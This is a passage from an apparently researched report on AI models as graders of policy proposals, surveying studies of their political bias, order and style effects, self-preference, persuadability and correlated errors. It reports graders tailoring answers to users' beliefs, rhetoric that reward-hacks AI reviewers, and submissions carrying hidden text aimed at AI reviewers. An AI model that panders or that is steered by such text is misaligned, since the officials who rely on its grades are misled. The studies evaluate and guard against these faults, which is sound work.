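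The 52 percent may also understate how well the judges followed the law. Posner and Saran doubt that the "most significant relationship" standard had only one right answer, because the legal materials allow other factors to count. If they are right, GPT-5's perfect score under that standard shows that it always chose the experimenters' reading, which closely resembles ambiguity collapse.

A policy grader that behaves like GPT-5 would be good at applying a rubric consistently, but it might give full marks to a proposal that meets every criterion even if the proposal would cause an obvious injustice. Asking it to "consider the wider consequences" may change its explanation but not its score. Officials can check for this by comparing its scores with and without that instruction.

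### The political leaning of graders

If models resolve contested terms in a consistent political direction, their grades could favour one side. Earlier studies mostly used questionnaires and found that models lean left. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with their votes on real referendums. On a Swiss election questionnaire, 66 models answered to the left of the average member of parliament. Barmettler then asked leading models to vote in 48 Swiss referendums, using summaries from the official voter booklets, and eight models gave usable results.

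On the questionnaire, the eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, and a model from the French company Mistral on 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests a preference for the status quo rather than for either side.

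Some models' answers depended heavily on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98 percent of votes, but the Mistral model did so on only half. Mistral's model voted yes 17 percent of the time in German and 82 percent in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42 percent of the Romansh questions.

The models may have memorised some of the results, since many of the votes took place before their training ended. This could also explain the shift to the centre, although Barmettler argues that it could not. The answers of a model that had memorised the results would match the positions of the parties that usually win, which in Switzerland are mostly parties of the centre. Two models did not do significantly worse on votes held after their release, but this is a weak check because there were only eight such votes for each.

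Models still leaned left when tested on other real decisions. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on more than 15,000 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the far right. These were small or old models such as GPT-4o mini, so the result may not hold for current ones.

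Chen and colleagues' most useful test for policy graders changed only the party named as each motion's sponsor. Most models became less supportive of a motion when the prompt named a right-wing party, and this effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. An agency can run this test on its own grader, and it can also remove sponsors' names before grading.

Newer measurements suggest that Grok differs from other leading models, although *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether it leans right. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of Swedish election issues, Grok's positions had the lowest average correlation with those of five other models. Grok strongly supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act and mildly opposed adding a third legal gender. The other five supported both on average, even though the two proposals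 have opposing aims. Models' apparent political positions may therefore partly reflect a tendency to agree with whatever the user proposes.

Models with different political leanings can still agree about how left-wing or right-wing a text is. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judge models chosen to span the political range in its own tests, and they agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, they scored a clearly left-wing answer at about 50, a clearly right-wing one at about −62 and a balanced one at about 16. Either the balanced answer leaned slightly left or all three judges misplaced the centre, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

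### What role should a grader have?

The most cautious option is to use graders only for facts, such as what a bill requires and what it would cost. People can check many of these answers, and elected officials remain responsible for the decision. But many words that seem factual contain a judgment. Calling a rule "burdensome" suggests that it costs more than it should. A factual report on the charge for AI developers could also mislead by giving the cost to companies and omitting what taxpayers would otherwise pay. Still, the restriction has some value even if the line between facts and values is blurred, because the grader doesn't make the final judgment.

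Another option is to let users set the weights, so that everyone can see how a change in priorities affects the ranking. A committee comparing proposals A and B only needs to agree on whether safety deserves more than 45 percent of the weight, not on an exact figure. If it decides before seeing the proposals, its members can't choose a weight to help a proposal they favour.

But people also need to understand the scales to know what effect the weights have. If a grader's safety scores range from 10 to 90 and its innovation scores only from 40 to 65, safety will determine most rankings even when the two are weighted equally. Explicit weights can also break a political agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an argument by Coyle and Weller (2020) that policymakers who use machine learning have to spell out their objectives, which exposes trade-offs and removes flexibility that helped to maintain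 consensus. Voters might reasonably want to see those trade-offs, even if the parties to the agreement would rather not show them.

A grader could instead give a separate verdict for each value outlook, such as one that puts liberty first and one that puts equality first. Officials would learn which proposals do well under every outlook and which depend on contested values. Separate verdicts would also give users more to challenge than the single star rating that Nesta tried and found too compressed. But someone would still have to choose the outlooks, and a model may represent them badly.

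In the war-crimes study, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how five fictional judges with different philosophies would rule. It predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would overturn it and one would reach no decision. When they asked it to decide the case itself using each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. It may therefore be better to ask a model how an egalitarian would judge a proposal than to tell it to be one. This was one case with an old model, so the approach needs testing on policies.

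The most ambitious option is to treat some moral judgments as better than others and grade them. People already think less of a moral judgment if it rests on factual errors, ignores the people it would harm, or changes when the person making it stands to gain. A grader could look for the same faults.

Critics can reply that these checks find bad reasoning but can't identify the right values. Someone could be well informed and consistent and still care about nobody outside their own country. But the checks are useful even without a theory of justice. For example, the Mistral model's votes in German and Romansh can't both reflect sound judgment about the same proposals.

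### Should anyone defer to a machine on moral questions?

Even if a grader made good moral judgments, it would not follow that an official should adopt them on trust. People defer to experts about medicine or the weather without much worry, but many philosophers think deferring on a purely moral question is different.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend says so. Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it or apply the reasons to a new case. Hills argues that people have strong reasons to seek this understanding, which testimony alone rarely provides. The argument seems even stronger for officials, who owe the people affected by a decision an explanation, which a grader's score of 72 for fairness doesn't provide.

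David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that other people's interests matter more than one's own moral understanding. If someone else is more likely to be right, a person who refuses to defer puts others at greater risk of being wronged. By this argument, an official who knew that a grader made fewer moral mistakes than the official did should follow it, at least when there is no time to work through the reasons.

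But the official would have difficulty knowing that. Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), points out that people can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but have no similarly independent check on a supposed moral expert. They can compare the expert's verdicts with their own moral views, but those views are also in question. Questions on which nearly everyone agrees provide a partial check, but an expert who answers these well may not answer disputed ones well.

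Taking advice from a grader is easier to justify than deferring to it. If a grader writes that a flat charge would drive small laboratories out of the market, the official can check whether that is true, decide how much it matters, and explain the decision to the developers who have to pay.

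## What sways an AI grader besides the merits of a proposal?

An official who takes advice from an AI grader should know whether the advice would change if the same proposal came second instead of first, or had a less famous author's name on it. Evaluators can test this without an answer key by changing one feature that should not matter, grading the proposal again and comparing the results.

### The order of the options

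*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested language models as judges on 15 court appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the original judges. Language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge set-ups, some with more reasoning than others, decided who should win. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the set-up.

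Some verdicts would have changed even if the arguments had stayed in the same order, because a model can answer the same question differently twice. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92 percent of the time at its higher reasoning setting. At that rate, two runs would disagree in 8 to 15 percent of cases, so its reversal rate of 11 percent is no evidence of an order effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time, so two runs would disagree in 3 to 6 percent of cases, but 18 percent of its verdicts reversed. Competing arguments may themselves make verdicts less stable, so repeating the trials in the same order would have been a better comparison than the runs without arguments.

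A judge can also be unstable without favouring either position overall. GPT-5-nano, on minimal reasoning, chose the first party 51 percent of the time, yet 58 percent of its verdicts reversed. The position-bias figures in *Reliability without Validity* measure only the overall preference for one position, so a figure near zero doesn't show that individual verdicts are stable. The figures range from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position in about 69 percent of its comparisons.

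The usual remedy for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict. This can produce many ties. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed between 24 and 53 percent of forced choices across four judges.

The order within a rubric also matters. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a fixed order with those from a balanced mix of orders. The top answer changed in 21 to 38 percent of cases, even for the judge with the least position bias. Shuffling removes the advantage of a particular position, but it did not always bring scores much closer to human ratings.

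### Length and confident writing

Longer answers have a small advantage in some tests. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7 percent of 149,290 comparisons. A word limit can reduce this advantage, but writers can still fit more points into the same space. When Suttle and Lillis limited arguments to 300 words, the number of separate points still affected some judges' choices. Qwen3-8B with reasoning chose the side with more points in 59 percent of trials, while Gemini 3 Pro at its lower setting did so in 43 percent.

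A confident tone can sway an AI grader. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in a confident and a cautious version, with the same methods and results. Six AI reviewers scored each version separately. All six preferred the confident version more often than the cautious one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet would have accepted 21 percent of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8 percent only in the cautious one. Whether the English sounded like a native speaker's made little difference.

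Most of this effect comes from lower scores for the cautious versions. All six reviewers scored these significantly below the originals, while only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The cautious versions contained about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals.

Some penalty for hedging may be fair, since "may reduce" claims less than "reduces". But an honest forecast of a law's effects needs many hedges, and a grader that penalises them will favour authors who leave them out. A grader can have this bias and still agree with experts. Sonnet had the strongest preference for confident writing, yet its scores agreed with human reviewers' slightly better than the reviewers' agreed with one another's.

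Telling the grader to ignore style doesn't reliably help. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two models rewrote 120 machine-learning papers in several ways and five AI reviewers scored them. Versions that emphasised the favourable comparisons in a paper's results got an acceptable score of 6 or more about 13 percentage points more often than versions that played them down. More sophisticated vocabulary and syntax made almost no difference.

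A stricter prompt required concrete evidence for high ratings and barred reviewers from rewarding presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average scores fell by 1.36 points, but the score gap between the two framings of the evidence grew from 0.46 to 0.72. Ho and colleagues' strict prompt similarly made models harsher but no more discerning.

### Names, experts and majorities

The stated source of a work can change its grade. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), attributing a manuscript to a flagship laboratory raised its average score by 0.25, and attributing it to a small team lowered the score by 0.72.

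The source can matter even more for a political statement. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent to zero when the researchers attributed it to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position. Its assessment seems to have been based on whether the statement suited the speaker rather than whether it was right.

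Hiding names removes cues about who the authors are. *Prestige over merit* (2025) estimates the effect of these cues by comparing reviews with and without author identities. Revealing the identities cut an AI reviewer's recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of its average rejection rate. Authors at less prestigious institutions got lower quality scores in every field.

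Other people's verdicts are harder to deal with because they are often in the same file as the proposal. When Yanjie He's models were given a false consensus among analysts, their accuracy at predicting the direction of a policy's effect fell to chance. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that one kind of cue about the majority's opinion lowered the average score given by Llama-3.1-8B, a small and old model, from 5.84 to 4.28.

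An expert's verdict may sway an AI grader even when the grader can check the facts itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which two AI judges inspected a database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also received a false note from an "expert", and it rejected the transfer. The paper cites earlier studies in which appeals to authority raised scores even when the prompt warned against them. Removing such verdicts from the file is therefore safer than telling the grader to ignore them. If an expert panel has good reasons for its view, the official can include those reasons without the verdict.

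### Does a grader favour its own work?

*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) shows that self-preference is harder to measure than it looks. The researchers collected 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and child protection. Three models, now old, wrote recommendations from the evidence in these reports. Each model then rated from 1 to 3 how well all the models' recommendations matched those written by people.

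Edwards and colleagues say that GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ scored their own recommendations higher. These are the average scores across the three collections, with and without an example in the writing prompt:

| Evaluator | GPT-4o's text, no example | Command R+'s text, no example | Llama 3's text, no example | GPT-4o's text, one example | Command R+'s text, one example | Llama 3's text, one example |
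|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.35 | 2.32 | 2.29 | 2.14 | 2.34 | 2.01 |
| Command R+ | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.08 | 1.99 |
| Llama 3 | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

All three evaluators ranked GPT-4o's recommendations first when no example was given and Command R+'s first when one was. With an example, GPT-4o scored Command R+'s recommendations well above its own. The simplest explanation is that the top-ranked recommendations matched the human ones better.

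*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated quality from self-preference more carefully. Ten models each chose sets of story elements from a fixed list, so no writing style could reveal which model had made a set. The models then scored all the sets on a 7-point scale without being told which model had chosen each one. Seven gave their own sets higher scores on average. But after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly every set the same score, the preference was 0.003 points, which is effectively zero.

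Adding labels brought back the grader's preference for its own work. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the source would remove the labels' effect, though ordinary text may still contain stylistic clues to who wrote it.

Graders may also favour AI writing in general. AI reviewers in *LLM-REVal* (2025) scored AI-written papers above matched human ones. For the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, people preferred the human paper in 56.7 percent of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3 percent. The AI reviewers were most likely to be wrong on these pairs, so they probably disagree less with people on a typical pair.

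### Agreement with the user

A grader may also adjust its answer to what the user seems to believe. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured this with 349 factual claims and prompts that ranged from sceptical to convinced. Other models estimated how likely each user seemed to think the claim was (*v*) and how likely each answer made it sound (*c*). The researchers then fitted

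logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100.

Suppose a model's answer to a neutral user makes a claim sound 50 percent likely. If another user sounds 90 percent sure that it's true, a model with a score of 28 would make the claim sound about 65 percent likely, and one with a score of 70 would make it sound 82 percent likely.

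In ordinary conversation, current flagship models scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). When users set a task that took the claim for granted, scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Fable 5 at 19. The researchers counted only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered to the user. An official who asks a model for a report on how a scheme will cut reoffending may therefore meet less resistance from it than one who asks whether the scheme will do so.

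*BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's message may contain real evidence, in which case changing the answer is rational. Botas and colleagues excluded prompts that supplied new evidence.

Suttle and Lillis's experiments suggest that an official who wants to test an objection should start a new conversation. They had each model judge a case on the facts, then gave it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55 percent of trials when the argument came as the user's reply to that verdict, but in only 11 percent when the same kind of argument came in a new prompt that didn't mention the verdict. The difference was small for Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly reversed for GPT-5.1. Presenting the objection as someone else's may also help, because *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that models agree more with beliefs stated in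 the first person.

### When should an argument change the verdict?

A judge has to listen to both sides, so Suttle and Lillis don't treat every change of mind as an error. They worry that the better advocate might win regardless of the merits. They had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 act as advocates and assigned them to sides at random. If only the merits counted, each advocate should have won about half the time.

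The stronger advocate in each pairing won 58 to 70 percent of trials on average, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, it won 63 to 91 percent. Part of the average margin is luck, because with about 100 trials per pairing, even a judge that decided by coin toss would typically produce a split of about 54 to 46.

Stronger models resisted one-sided arguments much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 changed their original verdict in 7 to 19 percent of trials when given a new prompt containing only an argument against it. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 29 to 44 percent of trials, and all the other judges in 70 to 93 percent. All these models are now old.

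The results were less clear when both sides argued. GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning seemed the hardest to persuade, but its verdicts also changed most often with the order. It probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones, so neither advocate gained much. Being hard to persuade can therefore be a sign of poor judgment.

It is only partly clear whether the AI judges responded to substance or style. In all eight comparisons, advocates that had seen the arguments from the real case beat copies of themselves that hadn't, winning 51 to 68 percent of trials. Substance evidently had some effect, though only one of the eight differences was statistically significant by itself. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Like the AI judges, both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. The AI judges found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it the worst. The graduates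 agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs, so their ratings are a weak standard for checking the AI judges.

When a policy grader changes its verdicts, the reasons matter more than the number of changes. Suppose a critic points out that New York's 72-hour period starts when a developer learns of an incident, not when it happens. A grader that had misread the clause should change its score, but it shouldn't change a score just because a critic has restated a familiar objection more eloquently. To check whether the point or its wording changed the score, an official can give a fresh copy of the grader the new point in one plain sentence. If the score changes just as much, the point was probably responsible.

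### Writing for the score

Authors adapt once they know what a grader rewards. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a detailed timetable appears in 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. A proposal with a timetable then has an 80 percent chance of being good. If authors learn that timetables earn points, all the good proposals and 95 percent of the bad ones might include one. A proposal with a timetable would then have only a 51 percent chance of being good, so the criterion would be almost useless. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being informative when people aim for it.

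Li and colleagues tested whether rewording research papers changes the scores AI reviewers give them. Models rewrote each paper to improve six kinds of wording at once, then revised it after reading an AI review. Opus 4.8's rewrites raised the share of reviews giving a score of 6 or more by 12.8 percentage points, without any new research. GPT-5.5's rewrites lowered that share by about 1 point. A second rewrite without the review did about as well, so reading the review didn't help.

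After rewriting, papers with low initial scores tended to score higher, while those with high initial scores tended to score lower. But an unusually low score is partly bad luck, so a second review of the unchanged papers would probably have shown some of the same pattern.

Some submissions have also carried text aimed at AI reviewers instead of human readers.

The easiest ways to raise a policy proposal's score may be to remove caveats and add pages of plausible procedure. An agency could keep its detailed checks secret and change them regularly, but applicants would then know less about what it wants. It could also review finished projects to see whether high scores on a criterion still correlate with good results.

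### How do human reviewers compare?

People share some of these faults and can very strongly favor famous names. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber and colleagues sent the same finance paper to several hundred reviewers. Of those shown only the little-known author's name, 65 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those shown no name and 23 percent of those shown only the name of his Nobel prize-winning co-author. This effect is far bigger than the 1.7 points in *Prestige over merit*, although the AI reviewer there rejected only about 7 percent of papers, so its rejection rate had little room to fall.

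The order of proposals may also sway an AI grader. Language models don't get tired, but they often use information in the middle of a long prompt less well than information at either end. An agency should therefore grade each proposal in a separate conversation. A study of Israeli parole hearings by Danziger and colleagues (2011) suggests that human judges are affected by both order and fatigue. Favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then recovered after a break. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline.

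AI reviewers may be fairer than people to non-native English writers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native, but the AI reviewers in their own study showed little sign of this.

### What averaging, masking and a common template can fix

Averaging removes random variation but leaves any bias that the grades share. If a grader has a bias *b* and random errors with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of *n* averaged grades is

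b² + σ²/n

When Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging ten reviews would reduce that to about 0.16, but it wouldn't change the 0.4-point gap between its scores for confident and cautious papers. Adding other models would help only if their biases differed, but all six reviewers preferred confident papers. Grading each pair of proposals in both orders and averaging the results does cancel a consistent preference for the first or second position.

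Masking names removes the effect of labels, but it can also hide useful information, because whether an agency can run a scheme depends partly on which agency it is. A grader could score the text without names, and someone could then assess the organisation's capacity separately.

Under a common template, a neutral model would rewrite every proposal in the same format and tone. Neither Macharla Vasu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this, but their results suggest that it would reduce the effects of hedging and emphasis. The rewrites would need to keep real uncertainty, perhaps by replacing "may" and "will" with probabilities from each proposal's authors. The choice of rewriter could also matter, given the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An agency could check the method by having the model rewrite a confident and a cautious version of one proposal, then comparing their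 scores.

None of these methods stops a grader from following the user's apparent wishes. Preventing that requires neutral questions. The methods also don't help when an author leaves out an inconvenient cost or adds a provision only to earn points. Someone who knows the subject still has to check for both.

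## Does shared reliance on AI graders make policy advice more alike?

*Homogenization* is a loss of variety in the proposals or advice that different people and bodies produce. A ministry whose AI grader undervalues unfamiliar ideas makes some poor choices. If thirty governments use that same grader, they may all make the same poor choices, and none can learn from a neighbour that tried something else.

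AI could make policy advice more alike in three ways. Officials in different places may ask language models for ideas and get similar ones. A shared grader may pick similar proposals out of a varied pool. Authors may also change their proposals to suit the grader. Researchers have measured the similarity of AI writing directly, though seldom on policy. The evidence about shared graders comes mostly from benchmarks and scientific peer review, and the evidence about authors adapting to graders comes from one small experiment. No published study appears to have tracked whether governments' policies became more alike after officials started using AI graders, so any claim about such an effect is an inference.

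### Do models propose the same things?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They used an embedding model to measure how similar the answers were. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

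Unrelated answers are a weak baseline because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. The original same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggested.

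Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5 percent of the metaphors from 15 newer models compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, and nobody knows whether a group of people would give more varied answers today. The researchers tried to collect people's answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) is the study closest to policy advice. They asked models from eight open families to describe the best solution to the climate crisis in a sentence, using 64 wordings of the request. They compared each model before and after *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher for large post-trained models than for small models without post-training. An increase that large would raise a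 20 percent chance of a mention to 92 percent. Mentions of alternative economic systems and of social or political change became rare. On poverty and homelessness, post-training made universal basic income and job retraining more common answers, and landlord and pension reform less common.

Part of this narrowing probably comes from asking the models for a single best solution. An official who asked for twenty options might see landlord reform on the list. The study also doesn't compare the models with people or judge whether the lost ideas were good. The models didn't all narrow in the same direction either, since small, fast commercial models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the open post-trained models did.

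*DOCKET* (2026) compares AI-written comments on proposed American regulations with real ones. The models' comments covered 78 to 99 percent of a proposal's provisions, and people's covered 46 percent. This wider coverage doesn't show more variety, because the models spread their points evenly while people concentrated on the few provisions that mattered to them. About three-quarters of the points from labour groups concerned safety, compared with 6 percent of the models' points. The models could imitate how a group sounds but often missed what it cares about and often took more moderate positions. An official who used AI personas in place of a consultation could get a thorough list of issues without learning which one would lead a union to oppose the rule.

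### Is the sameness getting worse?

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different factual claims models make about a topic. They collected 1.7 million answers from 27 models on 155 topics, broke them into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. If a share pᵢ of the claims falls in group *i*, the diversity score is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

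A model that made ten claims equally often would score 10, and one that repeated a single claim most of the time would score much less.

Newer models generally scored higher on diversity than older ones in every family except Qwen, but all of them scored below the top 40 pages from a Google search. Giving models search results increased diversity, and larger models tended to be less diverse than smaller ones. The comparison somewhat favors web search, since few officials read 40 pages, but an official who relies on one model's summary is still less likely to come across an unusual claim.

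Researchers disagree about where the sameness comes from. Peter and colleagues' results suggest that it comes from post-training, because models were most varied before it. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that post-training mostly reveals preferences a model already has. They gave a base model brief instruction training that included one metaphor for each of five topics. When the metaphor used a comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92 percent of its answers. When the metaphor was odd, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and mostly kept using the comparisons it already favoured. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only after the researchers repeated the example five to seven times.

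The two findings are compatible if early training determines which ideas a model produces most often and post-training makes it produce them even more often. If so, developers could probably restore some variety, but a few unusual examples wouldn't be enough. Fortier and colleagues tested metaphors in one small model, so their result is weak evidence about how a leading model would handle housing policy.

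### How a better grader can lower the total

Even if proposals stay varied, a shared grader can make the chosen ones less varied. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a tool can improve each user's choice and still make the combined result worse. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can make its own ranking or use a more accurate algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the remaining candidate it ranked highest.

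The same thing can happen to two foundations choosing proposals to fund. Suppose one proposal in a large pool is outstanding and the others are worth little. Each foundation's own panel has a 50 percent chance of ranking the outstanding proposal first, and an AI grader has a 70 percent chance. Any ranking that doesn't put it first puts it far down the list, and errors in separate rankings are independent.

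| Who ranks the proposals | Chance that one foundation funds the outstanding proposal |
|---|---|
| Two separate panels | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| One panel and the AI grader | 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 |
| The AI grader for both | 0.70 |

Each foundation is still more likely to get the outstanding proposal if it uses the AI grader, whatever the other foundation does. If the other uses the grader, a foundation's chance is 0.35 with the grader and 0.325 with its own panel. If the other uses a panel, the chance is 0.525 with the grader and 0.375 with its own panel. Both therefore choose the grader, and the outstanding proposal is more likely to go unfunded than if both had used panels.

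Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, each list's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, whoever chooses second must be better off when the first chooser used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. Not every more accurate algorithm does harm. In the example, a grader that found the outstanding proposal 80 percent of the time would beat two separate panels even when both foundations used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave.

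Laws differ from grants because two governments can pass the same law. If both governments use the AI grader, each has a 70 percent chance of choosing the outstanding policy, compared with 50 percent if they use separate panels, so the average government gains. But both miss that policy when the grader ranks another one higher, so the chance that neither chooses it rises from 25 to 30 percent. This matters if governments copy what worked elsewhere, because one government has to try a policy before others can copy it.

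### What is a panel of ten graders worth?

Averaging several graders' scores helps less if they make *correlated errors*, mistakes that they tend to make together. If each grader's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation *r*, the average of *n* graders has an error variance of

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

With ten graders and *r* = 0.6, this is 0.64 s². Ten independent graders would have reduced it to 0.1 s². The panel is worth

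n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent graders, which is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more graders could never raise this above 1/r, or about 1.7.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations by asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and counted as correct the answer that most of 100 people had chosen. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used pairs of chatbot answers for which a benchmark lists the better one. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same calculation for judges of product data in online shops.

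| Study | Graders | Average correlation | Worth in independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time by majority vote, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. Nine judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. Human annotators' errors also overlapped, but less. Across three datasets, their votes were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

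More accurate models seem to share more of their remaining mistakes. Hossain and colleagues' three leading models were each right on 91 to 93 percent of pairs, and their errors had the highest correlation in the table. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency across hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. Part of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate judges would all appear wrong on a mislabelled pair. Without an answer key, an agency can't easily measure how correlated its own policy graders' errors are. Scoring graders against one another can also reward a mistake they share.

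*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the baseline for expected agreement. Suppose two graders are each right on 90 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Someone who knew only their overall accuracy, 70 percent, would expect independent graders to agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of questions. These two would agree on 82 percent of the easy questions and 50 percent of the hard ones, or 66 percent overall, even if neither influenced the other.

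When Jo and colleagues allowed for how hard the questions were, most of the excess agreement that earlier studies had found between models shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. OpenAI's models appeared almost uncorrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but the correlation emerged as they added models from other companies.

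Kohli avoided that problem by estimating difficulty from how much people disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. The cause matters less to an official than to a researcher, because if ten graders all misjudge the hard proposals, averaging won't fix the result, whether they share a bias or the proposals are just difficult.

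### Early signs from peer review

Scientific conferences have used AI reviewers at scale for longer than governments have. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 60 papers submitted to ICLR. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Their written reviews of the same paper were also more similar than human reviews were (0.88 compared with 0.81), though this measure mixes wording with substance.

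To separate style from substance, Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, extracted the individual problems each reviewer raised. The overlap between two reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027. Reviewers raised about as many problems as before, but three reviews together contained 19.0 different problems, down from 19.9. In 2026–27, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Having a model reword human reviews raised their overlap by less than one percentage point, so style explains little of that gap.

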